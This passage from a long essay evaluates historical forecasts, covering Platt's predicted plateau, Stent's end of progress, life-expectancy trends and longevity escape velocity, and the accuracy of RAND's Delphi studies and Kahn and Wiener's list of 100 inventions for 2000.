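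Platt's forecast was most successful for travel. Four years earlier, Stine had looked at much the same speeds and predicted near-infinite speed, but Platt questioned how useful more speed would be. Magellan's expedition took three years to sail around the world in the sixteenth century. By 1945 a plane could make the trip in two weeks, as Principia Cybernetica Web notes, and by 1965 a jet could reach almost any point on the globe in less than a day. Platt doubted that cutting this to six hours, or even one, would make as much difference as the earlier gains had.

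Platt's reasoning about accelerators, the machines that physicists use to smash particles together, was sound but did not account for an invention. He doubted that their energy could rise another 100,000-fold by 2000, because the next machines would cost too much. The energy of a single beam rose only about 30-fold. But physicists learned to fire two beams at each other, which wastes much less energy than hitting a stationary target. A single beam hitting a stationary target would have needed about 60,000 times the energy available in 1965 to match the collisions in the largest American machine of the 1990s. An envelope curve would have given a better forecast than Platt's analysis of costs.

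His worst forecast was about computers. Their designers told him they could foresee machines 10 or 100 times faster, and he expected growth to level off after that because signals inside a machine cannot travel faster than light. The designers were nearly right for twenty years, since the fastest supercomputer of 1985 was about 600 times as fast as that of 1965. But engineers kept shrinking the parts and ran many processors at once, and by 2022 the fastest supercomputer was more than 300 billion times as fast as that of 1965. Sandberg (2018) concluded that computation was still far from its physical speed limits, while communication had already reached its own.

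Platt was therefore right that messages would not travel much faster, but the amount of information they carry kept growing. According to Ingenia's *Our 21st century information superhighway*, the internet's main links went from 50,000 bits per second to about 400 billion, an eight-million-fold increase. Platt also underestimated the effect of extending the networks. Connecting billions of people to the internet and giving them smartphones changed daily life a great deal.

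Platt could show that people had already reached the limit in travel and bombs or had no use for more. He knew only that a limit existed for computers, and he took the designers' caution as a sign that it was close. The limit set by the speed of light is as certain as any in physics, but he could not tell when computers would reach it because he did not know how small their parts could become.

Platt sometimes mistook conditions in rich countries for those of the whole world, as when he wrote that medicine had essentially wiped out malaria and tuberculosis. The two diseases together still kill more than 1.5 million people a year. His timing on population was good, since growth was close to its peak rate when he wrote. A Science 2.0 post also places a turning point around 1970, though it concedes that the link to a general levelling off is arguable. Platt calculated that in a population of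 constant size where everyone lives to about 80, a fifth of people would be under 15. The worldwide share has fallen from about 38% in 1965 to about a quarter.

### The crisis decade

Platt grew more alarmed over the next few years. His 1969 essay *What We Must Do* called for scientists to mobilise as they had in the Second World War and to set up research centres on the scale of Los Alamos. He estimated that over a century, communication had become about ten million times faster, travel a hundred times faster and data handling a million times faster, while weapons had become a million times more powerful and energy resources had grown a thousandfold. Energy use had grown only about tenfold, so he was presumably counting nuclear fuel that nobody had burned.

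Cauthen's *Christian Biopolitics* reprints the passage of the essay in which Platt compares humanity to a rocket on its launch pad, which might fly for a long time or explode during takeoff. Platt thought the crises of the next decade might kill everyone. In December 1972 he told Oltmans, in an interview published in *On Growth* (1974), that the world was passing through a change greater than ten industrial revolutions and Protestant reformations combined, all within twenty years. As evidence that the family was changing, he cited an estimate that 40,000 people around San Francisco were living in communes.

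The nuclear danger was real, but the timetable was much too short. In 1965 Platt repeated an estimate that humanity's "half-life" under nuclear threat was only 10 to 20 years, meaning an even chance of destruction in that time. If that risk had stayed constant, the chance of surviving until 2026 would have been between about 1.5% and 12%. Survival is some evidence that the risk was lower, although nobody would be here to record it if humanity had been destroyed. Platt also said that countries had to resolve the problem within 40 years, but they did not, and they still have thousands of nuclear warheads.

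The new plateau also did not arrive by 2005. Many more children go to school and far fewer people live in extreme poverty, but no coordinated world society exists and most adults still have to work. Platt had expected automation to force society to solve the problem of leisure within a decade or two.

### Gunther Stent and the end of progress

Platt exempted scientific knowledge and biology from the plateau he predicted. He reasoned that knowledge would keep accumulating even with a fixed number of scientists and a fixed budget. But Gunther Stent, a molecular biologist at Berkeley, predicted in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969) that progress in the arts and sciences would soon end altogether.

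*The Coming of the Golden Age* (1970), a pair of reviews by the Caltech professors Dickerson, a chemist, and Delbruck, a biologist, sets out Stent's argument. Progress had accelerated for millennia, Stent wrote, but people noticed it only about two centuries ago, when it became fast enough to see within a lifetime. He argued that progress had to have an upper limit, and expected it to get there within a few decades. He also thought progress would undo itself, because insecurity gives people the drive to master nature, and as life becomes safer, parents pass on less of that drive to their children. He saw the hippies around Berkeley as the first sign of this, and expected most people to end up living in idle contentment.

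Stent gave different reasons for different sciences. Chemistry and biology would run out of deep problems because their subject matter is finite. Physics has no such limit, he thought, but its experiments would become too expensive and its aims too obscure. Mathematics is also endless, but evolution may not have equipped the human brain for what remains. Dickerson complained that Stent was inconsistent in arguing that some sciences would end because their subjects are finite and that physics would end because its subject is infinite. Delbruck, who had worked with Stent at Caltech, was more sympathetic and called the book bold and important.

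The clearest evidence against Stent soon came from his own field. He thought molecular genetics had become respectable and dull, but within four years biologists were splicing genes from one organism into another. By 1977 they had practical ways to read DNA sequences, and in 2012 they turned a bacterial defence system into a cheap tool for editing genes. He had better grounds for worrying about the cost of physics, and in many fields each advance now takes more researchers than it used to. Rising costs slow progress, but we can't tell from them when it will end.

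His psychological theory also failed. If security destroyed the drive to do research, the safest and richest countries should have been the first to run short of scientists. Instead, South Korea became rich within two generations and now has one of the world's highest proportions of researchers.

Dickerson had answered this part of the argument in 1970 by imagining a scholar of hunting at the time farming began. The scholar would have predicted that well-fed people would lose the will to hunt and become idle. Instead, the surplus food freed some people to become full-time craftsmen, and writing and cities followed. But Dickerson also pointed out that farming itself soon stopped changing much. As late as 1700, most Europeans lived in a way that an early farmer would have recognised, so a plateau like the one Platt described had happened before and lasted for thousands of years.

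## Length of life: the expectation that ageing would be overcome

Adams and Stine had to argue from a curve of coal or speed to a change in human life, but a curve of length of life already measures something that happens to everyone. *Life expectancy* at birth is the average age at which babies born this year would die if death rates at every age stayed as they are now.

| | 1900 | 1950 | 2000 |
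|---|---|---|---|
| World, at birth | about 32 | 46 | 66 |
| United States, at birth | 49 | 68 | 77 |
| United States, years left at age 65 | 12 | 14 | 18 |

The world figure for 1900 is rough and obscures a wide gap between countries. Wilmoth (*In Search of Limits*) puts life expectancy then at around 50 years in the most advantaged countries and around 25 in many poorer ones.

Most of the rise in American life expectancy came from fewer deaths among the young. Nearly one child in five died before age five in 1900, and fewer than one in a hundred did in 2000. Preventing a death in infancy adds about seventy years to one life, so it raises the average a great deal. People who had reached 65 gained much less. They could expect to live to 77 in 1900 and 83 in 2000, and most of that gain came after 1950.

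In 1900 most families had lost a child or expected to. Such deaths have nearly disappeared, which is arguably a transformation of the human condition, and a larger one than any produced by the trends Adams and Stine charted. But this change can happen only once, and the forecasters in this section instead expected adults to stop growing old.

### Ageless by 2030

The futurist FM-2030 was born Fereidoun Esfandiary in 1930. According to BioEdge, he changed his name because he believed that by 2030 people would be "ageless" and have an excellent chance of living forever. Broderick quotes him as expecting in 1973 that people would be able to postpone ageing dramatically by 1985.

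In the manifesto that Mahmag's *FM2030- Esfandiari* reprints, FM-2030 claimed that living beings were, for the first time, leaving the planet and transforming their biology to overcome ageing and death. The first claim was true, since astronauts had just walked on the Moon. In 1973 the best evidence for the second was that rats on restricted diets lived longer. FM-2030 died in 2000, aged 69. Stine's forecast that people born after 2000 would not die of old age had no better support.

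In 1996 a team at British Telecommunications predicted that the average Western lifespan would reach 100 by 2020, a forecast Broderick called modest. Western life expectancy was then about 77, so it would have needed to rise by 23 years in 24 years. By 2020 it was a little over 80 in Western Europe and about 77 in the United States.

Aubrey de Grey, a British theorist of ageing, proposed how ageing might be overcome. In *Escape Velocity*, de Grey (2004) starts from seven kinds of molecular and cellular damage that build up with age, rather than extending the life-expectancy curve, and argues that medicine could repair this damage instead of only slowing it down. If the first treatments added 30% to healthy life, their users would gain about 20 years, and in that time researchers could develop better treatments that added another 30%, and so on. If treatments improved fast enough, a person's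 remaining life expectancy would rise as the years passed. De Grey called this "actuarial escape velocity". It is now usually called *longevity escape velocity* and often described as the point at which each year adds more than a year of life.

On this argument, people who are already frail when the first treatments arrive would gain a few decades, while people slightly younger might never become frail. De Grey estimated that the first person to live to 1,000 is probably only five to ten years younger than the first to live to 150. The argument, like an envelope curve, depends on the next technology arriving before the current one reaches its limit.

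He also thought it highly probable that within ten years researchers would treble the remaining lifespan of mice already two-thirds of the way through a normal life. For people, he expected effective treatments to take at least 25 years and possibly 100. Researchers had not achieved the mouse result by 2014, but he had made that forecast conditional on funding of perhaps $100 million a year, and his programme never had that much.

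### Why steady progress adds years in a straight line

In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz found that adult death rates rise exponentially with age. As Gavrilov and Gavrilova (2019), in *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors*, put it, they double about every eight years. If m is the death rate at age x, then

m = a·e^(bx)

where a sets the overall level and b is how fast the rate climbs with age. A doubling every eight years makes b about 0.087. *A unifying theory of aging and mortality* (2025) found 0.085 for American men in the 2010s.

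Suppose a medical advance halves the death rate at every age. A 58-year-old now faces the risk that a 50-year-old used to face, and a 78-year-old faces the risk that a 70-year-old used to face, so people live about eight years longer. Halving the rates again adds only another eight years.

Now let death rates fall by a fraction f every year. After t years the equation is

m = a·e^(bx − ft)

and the curve has moved by (f/b)t years, which is a straight line. At 2% a year, death rates take about 34 years to halve. Eight years of life every 34 years is 2.3 years per decade. So even exponential progress against death, kept up for a century, produces only linear growth in length of life.

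The rule works well for Japan. Missov and Lenart (2011), in *Linking period and cohort life-expectancy linear increases in Gompertz proportional hazards models*, found that Japanese death rates between the ages of 30 and 95 fell by about 2.7% a year from 1960 to 2008. That implies a gain of 3.1 years per decade, and Japanese life expectancy rose by about three.

Curing a single disease would add little to life expectancy. Cancer causes about a fifth of American deaths. If that share were the same at every age, a complete cure would lengthen the average life by about two and a half years, because the people it saved would soon die of something else. De Grey's first 20 extra years of life would require death rates to fall by more than 80% at every age.

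The same equation gives how fast death rates must fall for escape. The death rate rises 9% with each year of age, so an annual fall of 8.3% at every age cancels the effect of growing a year older. Life expectancy then rises by one year every year, and each person's risk of dying stays constant for life. De Grey, using a slightly steeper curve, put the required fall at about 10%. Someone whose annual risk stayed at one in a thousand, roughly that of a 30-year-old, would live another 1,000 years on average, while someone whose risk stayed at one in twenty, like that of an 80-year-old, would live another 20. This is why de Grey's 1,000-year-old and 150-year-old could be so close in age.

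Escape velocity therefore requires death rates to fall about three times as fast as they did in Japan during its best half-century, and to keep falling at that rate, so continuing the existing trend would not achieve it.

### The line from 1840

Oeppen and Vaupel (2002), in *Broken limits to life expectancy*, plotted the highest female life expectancy of any country in each year. This record rose by about 2.5 years per decade for 160 years, from a little more than 45 years for Swedish women in 1840 to almost 85 for Japanese women at the end of the period. The points lie very close to a straight line.

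The paper also listed experts who had said the rise must stop. In 1928 the American statistician Louis Dublin calculated a maximum life expectancy of 64.75 years. He had no data for New Zealand, where the life expectancy of non-Maori women had already passed 65.9. In 1990 S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues wrote that people aged 50 should not expect more than another 35 years without a breakthrough against ageing itself, and Japanese women passed that limit in 1996. The limits that had been broken were exceeded, on average, five years after publication.

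Oeppen and Vaupel therefore advised governments to assume that the trend would continue, which would bring record life expectancy to 100 years in about six decades. They did not predict an end to ageing, and wrote that modest annual gains "will never lead to immortality".

Such a long linear rise is good evidence against claims of a limit just above the present record. It is weaker evidence that the rise will continue, because different causes produced different parts of it. Before 1950 most of the gain came from fewer deaths among the young, whose mortality Gompertz's law does not describe. Afterwards more of it came from lower mortality among people over 65. The two processes may have produced similar slopes partly by luck. *Will life expectancy increase indefinitely by three months every year?*, from the French demographic institute INED, re-examined the data and concluded that life expectancy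 rose more slowly during the fight against heart disease than during the earlier fight against infections.

Vaupel, Villavicencio and Bergeron-Boucher (2020), in *Demographic Perspectives on the Rise of Longevity*, admitted that the causes of the straight line "are not well understood", but still defended extrapolation. They argued that death rates depend on so many things that no single obstacle or invention is likely to bend the trend much, and that experts who relied on their own judgement had consistently forecast too low. The trend continued despite two world wars and the Spanish flu.

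But the forecast depends on which quantity a forecaster extrapolates. For Japanese women in 2070, Vaupel and colleagues got 102.8 years by extending life expectancy itself and 96.6 by extending the death rate at each age separately. The second figure is lower because death rates have fallen more slowly among the very old, and these slower declines matter more as more people survive to those ages. The first forecast was also uncertain, with a 95% range of 90 to 115 years.

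So far the lower forecasts look more accurate. The line implied a record life expectancy of about 90 by 2024. Japanese women's life expectancy that year was 87.1, the same as in 2016, and Hong Kong women's was only about a year higher.

### Evidence of a slowdown

In 2024, Olshansky and three colleagues returned to the question in *Nature Aging*, comparing death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, plus Hong Kong and the United States. Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* reports that gains in life expectancy slowed everywhere except South Korea and Hong Kong. The pandemic cannot explain the slowdown, because the data stop in 2019.

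The study also calculated what share of children born in 2019 would reach 100 at current death rates. The average across the ten populations was 5.1% of girls and 1.8% of boys, according to *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, an article on the longevity site lifespan.io. Hong Kong had the highest figures, 12.8% of girls and 4.4% of boys. A life expectancy of 110 would require curing most of the major causes of death.

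Olshansky called this a definitive confirmation of his 1990 paper, in which he had also judged an average lifespan above 85 highly unlikely. He was half right, since Japan's average for both sexes together was still just below 85 in 2019, but the limit he had set for people aged 50 had been exceeded long before.

His measure of failure was also strict, since the study defined "radical life extension" as a gain of three years per decade. According to University of Illinois Chicago's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*, the average gain in life expectancy since 1990 was six and a half years, or about 2.2 years per decade. That falls short of the definition but is close to what a steady 2% annual fall in death rates would produce. The stronger evidence for his conclusion is that gains shrank within the period.

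A second study looked at generations instead of calendar years. Ordinary life expectancy combines the death rates of people of all ages in one year. *Cohort* life expectancy follows the people born in one year through their lives. It is higher when death rates are falling, because today's babies will face lower death rates in old age than old people do now. In Missov and Lenart's example, a country has an ordinary life expectancy of 80 that rises by 2.5 years per decade, and its newborns can expect to live to about 104. Predictions that most of today's children will reach 100 depend on this effect and assume that death rates will keep falling.

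In *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (2025), Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas tested whether life expectancy would keep rising at its earlier pace for people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries. In the leading countries, each cohort born between 1900 and 1938 could expect to live 0.46 years longer than the one before. At that pace, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. Six forecasting methods instead gave gains of 0.22 to 0.29 years per cohort, 37% to 52% slower, and none of the cohorts studied was forecast to live to 100 on average.

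In Switzerland, more than half of the slowdown came from children under five, and 70% from people under 20. The researchers did not have to forecast these deaths, because everyone in the study had already passed those ages. So few children now die that preventing more of these deaths can add little to life expectancy.

Andrade and colleagues also tested the methods on old data (hindcasting) by forecasting how long people born between 1919 and 1938 would live and comparing the results with what happened. Some methods had been too pessimistic. An error of the same size now would account for 79% of the gap between the new forecast and the old trend for one of the most widely used methods, but only 13% for the most accurate. When they doubled the future rate of improvement at every age, the Swiss gain rose from 0.20 to 0.32 years per cohort, still well below the old pace. This makes a return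 to the old trend unlikely for people now alive, unless medicine advances at much more than double its present rate. De Grey's scenario assumes that it will, so the test does not rule his scenario out.

### The replies

Dmitri Jdanov and Domantas Jasilionis of the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research replied to Olshansky in the same journal. *Optimistic versus pessimistic scenarios for future life expectancy* (2024) accepts that further gains will be hard, but argues that forecasters should look at the longest-lived groups within each country, because if those groups are still gaining, the rest can follow.

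Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, examined life expectancy in 450 regions of Western Europe, home to about 400 million people. In the 10% of regions with the lowest life expectancy, men gained 129 days a year in the 1990s but only 59 in the 2010s. In the 10% with the highest, the gain for men fell only from 90 days to 77. Bonnet and colleagues concluded that there is still room to extend life. They traced much of the slowdown to deaths between the ages of 55 and 74, which are often preventable and which rose in large parts of Germany and France.

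This is convincing for men. The figures for women are less encouraging, since their annual gain in life expectancy in the leading regions fell from 60 days to 44, or 1.2 years per decade. That is half the pace of Oeppen and Vaupel's line, and women have always set the record for life expectancy.

De Grey made a different complaint to lifespan.io. He said Olshansky's paper gave solid evidence that lives will not get much longer without a breakthrough against ageing, but that its title called such breakthroughs "implausible" with no basis. This is a fair objection, because death rates from 1990 to 2019 can show how well existing medicine works but contain almost no information about treatments that nobody has invented. Olshansky partly agrees, and calls the limit "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall" that research on ageing might break. Evidence against the ceiling would have to come from that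 research in humans.

### Slowing ageing in people

Medicine has postponed the effects of ageing without clearly slowing ageing itself. Vaupel and colleagues found that, over 50 years, the age at which people in four rich countries faced a given risk of death rose by about ten years. In Gompertz's equation, *a* has fallen a great deal, while *b*, the speed at which risk climbs with age, has hardly changed. Data that Susan Alberts presented at a symposium on several primate populations similarly suggest that life expectancy can keep rising but that the rate of ageing probably cannot be slowed (summarised in Christensen 2023, *Biodemography of Aging, Celebrating James W. Vaupel, PhD*).

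Biologists have had more success extending the lives of short-lived animals. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* (2025) recounts that silencing a single gene can nearly double a worm's life, and that clearing out worn-out cells or partly resetting old ones has lengthened the lives of mice. De Grey himself warned in 2004 that some of these gains would be proportionally smaller in people. He argued that drugs that imitate a restricted diet might add about the same number of years in a long-lived species as in a short-lived one.

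By late 2026 nobody had shown that any treatment slows ageing as a whole in people, or makes healthy people live longer by doing so. A trial that waited for deaths would take decades, so researchers use "ageing clocks", which estimate a person's biological age from chemical marks on DNA. In the American CALERIE trial, healthy adults ate about 12% less for two years. One clock showed ageing slowed by 2% to 3%, and two others showed no change. Even if a 3% slowing were real and lasted for fifty years, it would reduce ageing by only a year and a half. In a Swiss trial, three years of omega-3 supplements lowered biological age by three or four months on some clocks. Rapamycin reliably lengthens the lives of mice. In a year-long trial in people, it had no effect on body fat, which the trial was designed to measure, though women on the higher dose gained some muscle.

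Customers have turned to longevity clinics without waiting for better results. The world had fewer than a hundred such clinics in 2013 and more than three thousand a decade later, according to The New Yorker's *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* (2025). The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis has also set up a prize for a treatment that, by 2030, restores older people's muscles, minds and immune systems to their condition at least ten years earlier. That would be a remarkable achievement, but one success would not show that the next would follow in time.

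Several forecasts of escape velocity are still open. FM-2030's date is four years away. Ray Kurzweil expects people who look after their health to reach escape velocity by about the early 2030s, and de Grey has more recently given even odds for the second half of that decade. De Grey's 2004 estimate for human treatments, at least 25 years and perhaps 100, cannot be proved wrong before the next century. One good year of statistics would not prove any of these forecasts right. American death rates, adjusted for age, fell by 6% in 2023, most of the decline that escape velocity requires, but they fell because the pandemic was ending.

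The longest-running test began in 2000, when the biologist Steven Austad bet Olshansky that the first person to reach 150 had already been born. The record is 122 years, set by Jeanne Calment of France, who died in 1997, though some researchers doubt her age. Some demographers have found that the risk of death levels off after 105 at about 50% a year, while Gavrilov and Gavrilova found that it keeps rising once they remove people whose ages they cannot confirm. Even if the risk does level off, a person aged 110 has about one chance in a trillion of reaching 150. Austad told lifespan.io that he and Olshansky had always agreed that he could win only if researchers made a breakthrough against ageing, probably by the middle of this century.

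## One hundred inventions expected by the year 2000

The forecasters of energy, speed and lifespan each followed one or a few curves. In the 1960s, researchers at American think tanks began forecasting dozens of developments at once, from weather control to pocket telephones. A hundred forecasts by the same people allow us to calculate a success rate, whereas a single success may be luck, as Julian Simon's winning bet on metal prices may have been.

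The people who drew up these lists wanted to make forecasting a discipline. In *Analysis of the Future*, Helmer (1967) welcomed a new attitude among planners, who were giving up "haphazard intuitive gambles" for sober analysis. Olaf Helmer worked at RAND, a Californian research organisation that advised the US Air Force, and had helped develop RAND's best-known forecasting method.

### The RAND questionnaires

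The method, called Delphi, collects experts' opinions without letting them meet. In a meeting, people may follow the most eminent or eloquent person, or defend a view because they have already stated it in public. The experts instead fill in questionnaires separately. The organisers then send everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, and the experts can revise their own.

Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, used Delphi to look up to fifty years ahead. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire, about half of them RAND staff or consultants. Six panels dealt with science, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel answered four questionnaires, about two months apart. The science panel worked like this:

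1. Members listed inventions that the world urgently needed and could have within 50 years. The organisers reduced these to 49.
2. Members estimated how likely each invention was to arrive in each of several periods. From this the organisers worked out the year by which each member gave it an even chance. They then took the median, or middle answer, and the range covering the middle half of the answers.
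3. Members learned what the majority thought, and those who disagreed gave their reasons.
4. Members read the reasons and gave their final dates.

The answers usually converged when the organisers repeated a question, with the middle half typically ending up spread over five-eighths as many years as before. But experts can agree and still be wrong, and some of the dates were unstable. For socially accepted drugs that change personality, the median went from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983. Gordon and Helmer guessed that clearer wording had brought the answers closer together, but were even less sure why the median had moved.

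The experts disagreed more about distant events. When the median date for an event was 2000, 36 years away, the middle half of the answers ran on average from 1988 to 2024.

| Forecast | Median date | Middle half of answers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide satellite communication | 1968 | 1967–1970 | Achieved in 1969 |
| Fusion power | 1986 | 1980–2000 | No fusion plant supplies a grid |
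| Control of regional weather | 1990 | 1987–2000 | Not achieved |
| Machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | 1984–2000 | AI models came near this in the mid-2020s |
| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | 1983–2000 | Vaccines still target particular diseases |
| Correcting some hereditary defects by changing genes | 2000 | 1990–2010 | First clear successes around 2000 |
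| Passenger travel by ballistic rocket | 2000 | 1985–never | Not achieved |

The forecast about genes was remarkably good, since biologists in 1964 had not finished working out the genetic code. The one about satellites was much easier, because members of the space panel knew what the government planned to launch over the next few years. Their dates for that period were close together and fairly accurate, but beyond those plans they were far too optimistic. Gordon and Helmer's picture of the future, assembled from the panels' answers, includes a permanent Moon base by 1984 and a human landing on Mars by 2000.

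The population panel made the opposite mistake. It rightly expected growth to slow, but too soon. Its forecast of 5.1 billion people for 2000 was further from the actual 6.2 billion than even the figure from von Foerster's doomsday formula.

Gordon and Helmer did not claim that these dates were reliable. They wrote that such a study could not hope to find unexpected breakthroughs, and that perhaps most of their questions were ambiguous. Companies, governments and universities still went on to publish hundreds of studies using the same Delphi method, in the Soviet Union and Japan as well as the West, according to a later critical analysis from RAND.

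### Kahn and Wiener's surprise-free world

Herman Kahn, a physicist known for his studies of nuclear war at RAND, co-founded the Hudson Institute in 1961. In 1967 he and the sociologist Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which made Kahn the leading figure in professional futurology. Time's review, *The Shape of Tomorrow*, called the pair "professional prophets" and listed the Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission among the institute's clients.

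Kahn and Wiener summarised their method in an article for *Toward the Year 2000*, a 1967 issue of the journal *Daedalus* by a commission of American scholars. They began with thirteen trends in Western society, most of which they traced back hundreds of years. These included the growth of knowledge, wealth, population, cities, literacy and the power to destroy on a mass scale, as well as the acceleration of change itself. They thought all thirteen would very probably continue for at least 33 more years, though some might level off after that.

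They built a "surprise-free" projection from the trends, leaving out major wars, depressions, revolutions and similar events. They did not expect history to follow it. They pointed out that hardly anyone in 1900 or 1933 would have foreseen the next third of a century, and wrote that 33 years without many surprises would be very surprising.

Kahn and Wiener projected a population of 6.4 billion for 2000, about 4% too high, whereas continuing the existing growth would have given 7.2 billion. Their projection of American output was less accurate. They gave a range from under $1,500 billion to nearly $4,000 billion in 1965 dollars, with a best estimate close to the top. That estimate implied growth of about 5% a year, the pace of the boom at the time. Growth averaged about 3.5%, which put output in 2000 at roughly $2,300 billion. They also expected the Soviet Union to have 350 million people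 in 2000, but it broke up in 1991.

The best-known part of Kahn and Wiener's work is a list of 100 technical innovations for the last third of the century. It ranges from new uses of lasers to programmed dreams and artificial moons for lighting large areas at night. They thought each item was important enough to make a significant difference by itself. The list begins with 25 inventions that most people would welcome, followed by 25 controversial ones. They included the other 50 partly to show that anyone could produce a list of this length "fairly easily". G. Harry Stine, who had predicted near-infinite speed by 1982, was one of four people they thanked for suggestions.

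### How many of the hundred arrived

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to rate each item on the list from 1, for a truly remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that left them wondering what the authors had been thinking. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, about 45% of the items counted as accurate.

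An item needed an average score of 2 or better to pass, which is fairly strict. It failed if seven judges gave it a 2, meaning a good prediction that had come true, and the eighth gave it a 3, meaning "not yet". The judges also differed greatly in how many items they thought had happened. Rantanen (2007), another forecaster who went through the list, counted only about 20.

The four best-rated items were cheap worldwide communication, widespread use of computers in business, television broadcast by satellite directly to homes, and multiple uses for lasers. The four worst-rated were human hibernation for hours or days, human hibernation for months or years, nuclear explosives for jobs such as mining and digging, and cheap, effective defence against ballistic missiles.

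Albright also sorted the items into nine fields. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, compared with at most half in any other field, including health, materials, transport and aerospace. Albright explained this by Moore's law and other steady trends that made computing cheaper and more capable. This is plausible, and it is good evidence for extrapolation in that one field. But it also means that the computing forecasts did not succeed independently, because home computers, pocket phones and automated banking all depended on cheap electronics. If chips had stopped improving in 1975, most of these forecasts would have failed together, so the 80% partly reflects one correct assumption counted many times.

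### Were Kahn and Wiener overconfident?

Whether 45% is a good score depends on how sure Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that for each of the 100 items one could find a responsible opinion that it had "a great likelihood" of arriving before 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. If they meant that 90 to 95 of the items would arrive, they were wrong about half the list. People without training in forecasting do much better on general knowledge questions, where they tend to be right 70% to 80% of the time when they say they are 90% sure.

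Muehlhauser also considers a more generous reading, in which "a great likelihood" means a chance between 65% and 90%. On that reading, Kahn and Wiener expected about 60 to 85 items to come true, which is still too many. But he prefers the stricter reading because of their second list, of 25 "less likely" possibilities. They described these as even bets, give or take a factor of five, or chances between 17% and 83%. If they thought every item on the main list was likelier than every item on the second, they must have given each main-list item a chance above 83%.

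This last step relies heavily on a loose remark, which may mean only that the second list was less likely overall. But the case that the forecasts were overconfident doesn't depend on it. The Daedalus article introduced the main list as areas in which innovation "will almost certainly occur", and the misses were spread over too many unrelated fields for one piece of bad luck to explain them.

The first of three problems Muehlhauser notes with judging the list is that nobody in 1967 asked other experts how likely the same 100 items were, so there is no baseline for telling impressive successes from obvious ones. For instance, large companies already used computers, so predicting that more of them would took little foresight. Fred Iklé had warned in the same issue of Daedalus that one can make many trivial or useless predictions that turn out to be true.

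Some items are also vague. Item 66, "new techniques for keeping physically fit or acquiring physical skills", could hardly fail, and the judges disagreed widely about items like this. It is also unclear how far Kahn and Wiener meant to predict anything, because they wrote that their book does not attempt to "predict" any particular aspect of the future, yet they also used the words "almost certainly".

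### Other forecasters and other methods

Earlier forecasters had a similar record. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions made by Americans in that period with what followed, and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. General technical expertise improved accuracy slightly at best, and expertise in the particular subject did not improve it. Predictions that things would stay the same were right about as often as predictions of change.

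Wise also found that people predicted the effects of technology significantly less well than the technology itself. Forecasts of how an invention will change people's lives therefore deserve less confidence than forecasts of the invention.

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), a study for Open Philanthropy, covers 435 forecasts made at least ten years ahead, drawn from 16 documents that include Kahn and Wiener's book and the RAND study. A forecast counted as successful if the event happened close enough to the predicted date, with an allowed error of 30% of the time between the forecast and that date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 therefore had to come true between 1997 and 2003.

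| Method | Forecasts checked | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Extending trends in numerical data | 80 | 48% |
| Extending trends described in words | 37 | 41% |
| Mathematical models | 109 | 38% |
| Scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Asking experts | 61 | 16% |

Extending a numerical trend worked about three times as often as asking experts, a gap too large to be chance. This gives some support to those who forecast from trends. However, nearly all of the expert forecasts came from the RAND study, so the gap may reflect those panels more than experts in general. The trend forecasts were also mostly about quantities such as city populations or the performance of space technology, not about changes in how people live.

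Of the 58 expert forecasts in the final analysis, only 19 had come true, on average six years earlier than predicted. Some of these were early because they described things that already existed. For example, the weapons panel expected soldiers to have light, rocket-type weapons in the future, but the US Army had introduced the bazooka in 1942.

The evidence is weak for Mullins's conclusion that every method beats an uninformed guess. Mullins estimates that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time, while the experts succeeded 17% of the time once the most extreme errors had been removed. The statistical test assumed that each method was at least as good as guessing unless the data clearly showed otherwise, and 58 forecasts were too few to show that a method was worse.

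Forecasts for more than 20 years ahead succeeded about as often as ten-year forecasts, 36% of the time against 34%, but they were held to a much looser standard. The 30% rule allows an error of nine years in a 30-year forecast and only three in a ten-year one.

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, viewed such records more favorably. In 2022 Arb Research, a consultancy, scored old predictions by three science fiction writers for him. Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke had been right in a little under half of the cases with a clear answer, and Robert Heinlein in about a third. In his essay on the results, "The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine", Karnofsky argued that they gave no reason to dismiss long-range forecasting as hopeless.

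He and Muehlhauser can both be right. A forecaster who is right nearly half the time about unusual inventions decades ahead may know something useful, but he is still overconfident if he calls them almost certain. Two novelists scored about as well as the Hudson Institute, which is less flattering to the professionals, although the predictions differed in difficulty and different people judged them.

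### The inventions that would have changed the human condition

Most of Kahn and Wiener's hundred items would not have transformed the human condition even if all had arrived on time. A few might have, but the predictions of these were less accurate than the predictions of ordinary improvements.

| Item on the list | By 2000 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap home video recording | Common in rich countries | On almost every phone |
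| Two-way pocket phones | Common in rich countries | Most adults in the world have one |
| Satellite television | Common | Streaming has overtaken it in many countries |
| Longer lives, postponed ageing and limited rejuvenation | Longer lives only | No proven treatment for ageing |
| Direct improvement of human analytical ability by machines or chemicals | No | No |
| Extensive use of robots | Mainly in factories | Also in warehouses, but still few in homes |

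Most of the successful items predicted that something that already existed would become cheaper or more common. By 1967 engineers had built lasers, communication satellites, video recorders and business computers, but they didn't know how far prices would fall. A steady cost trend is good evidence about that. Nobody had slowed ageing in a human being, so there was no trend to extend. An item could also fail even though the technology existed. Nuclear explosives could already move a great deal of earth, but few people would accept the fallout.

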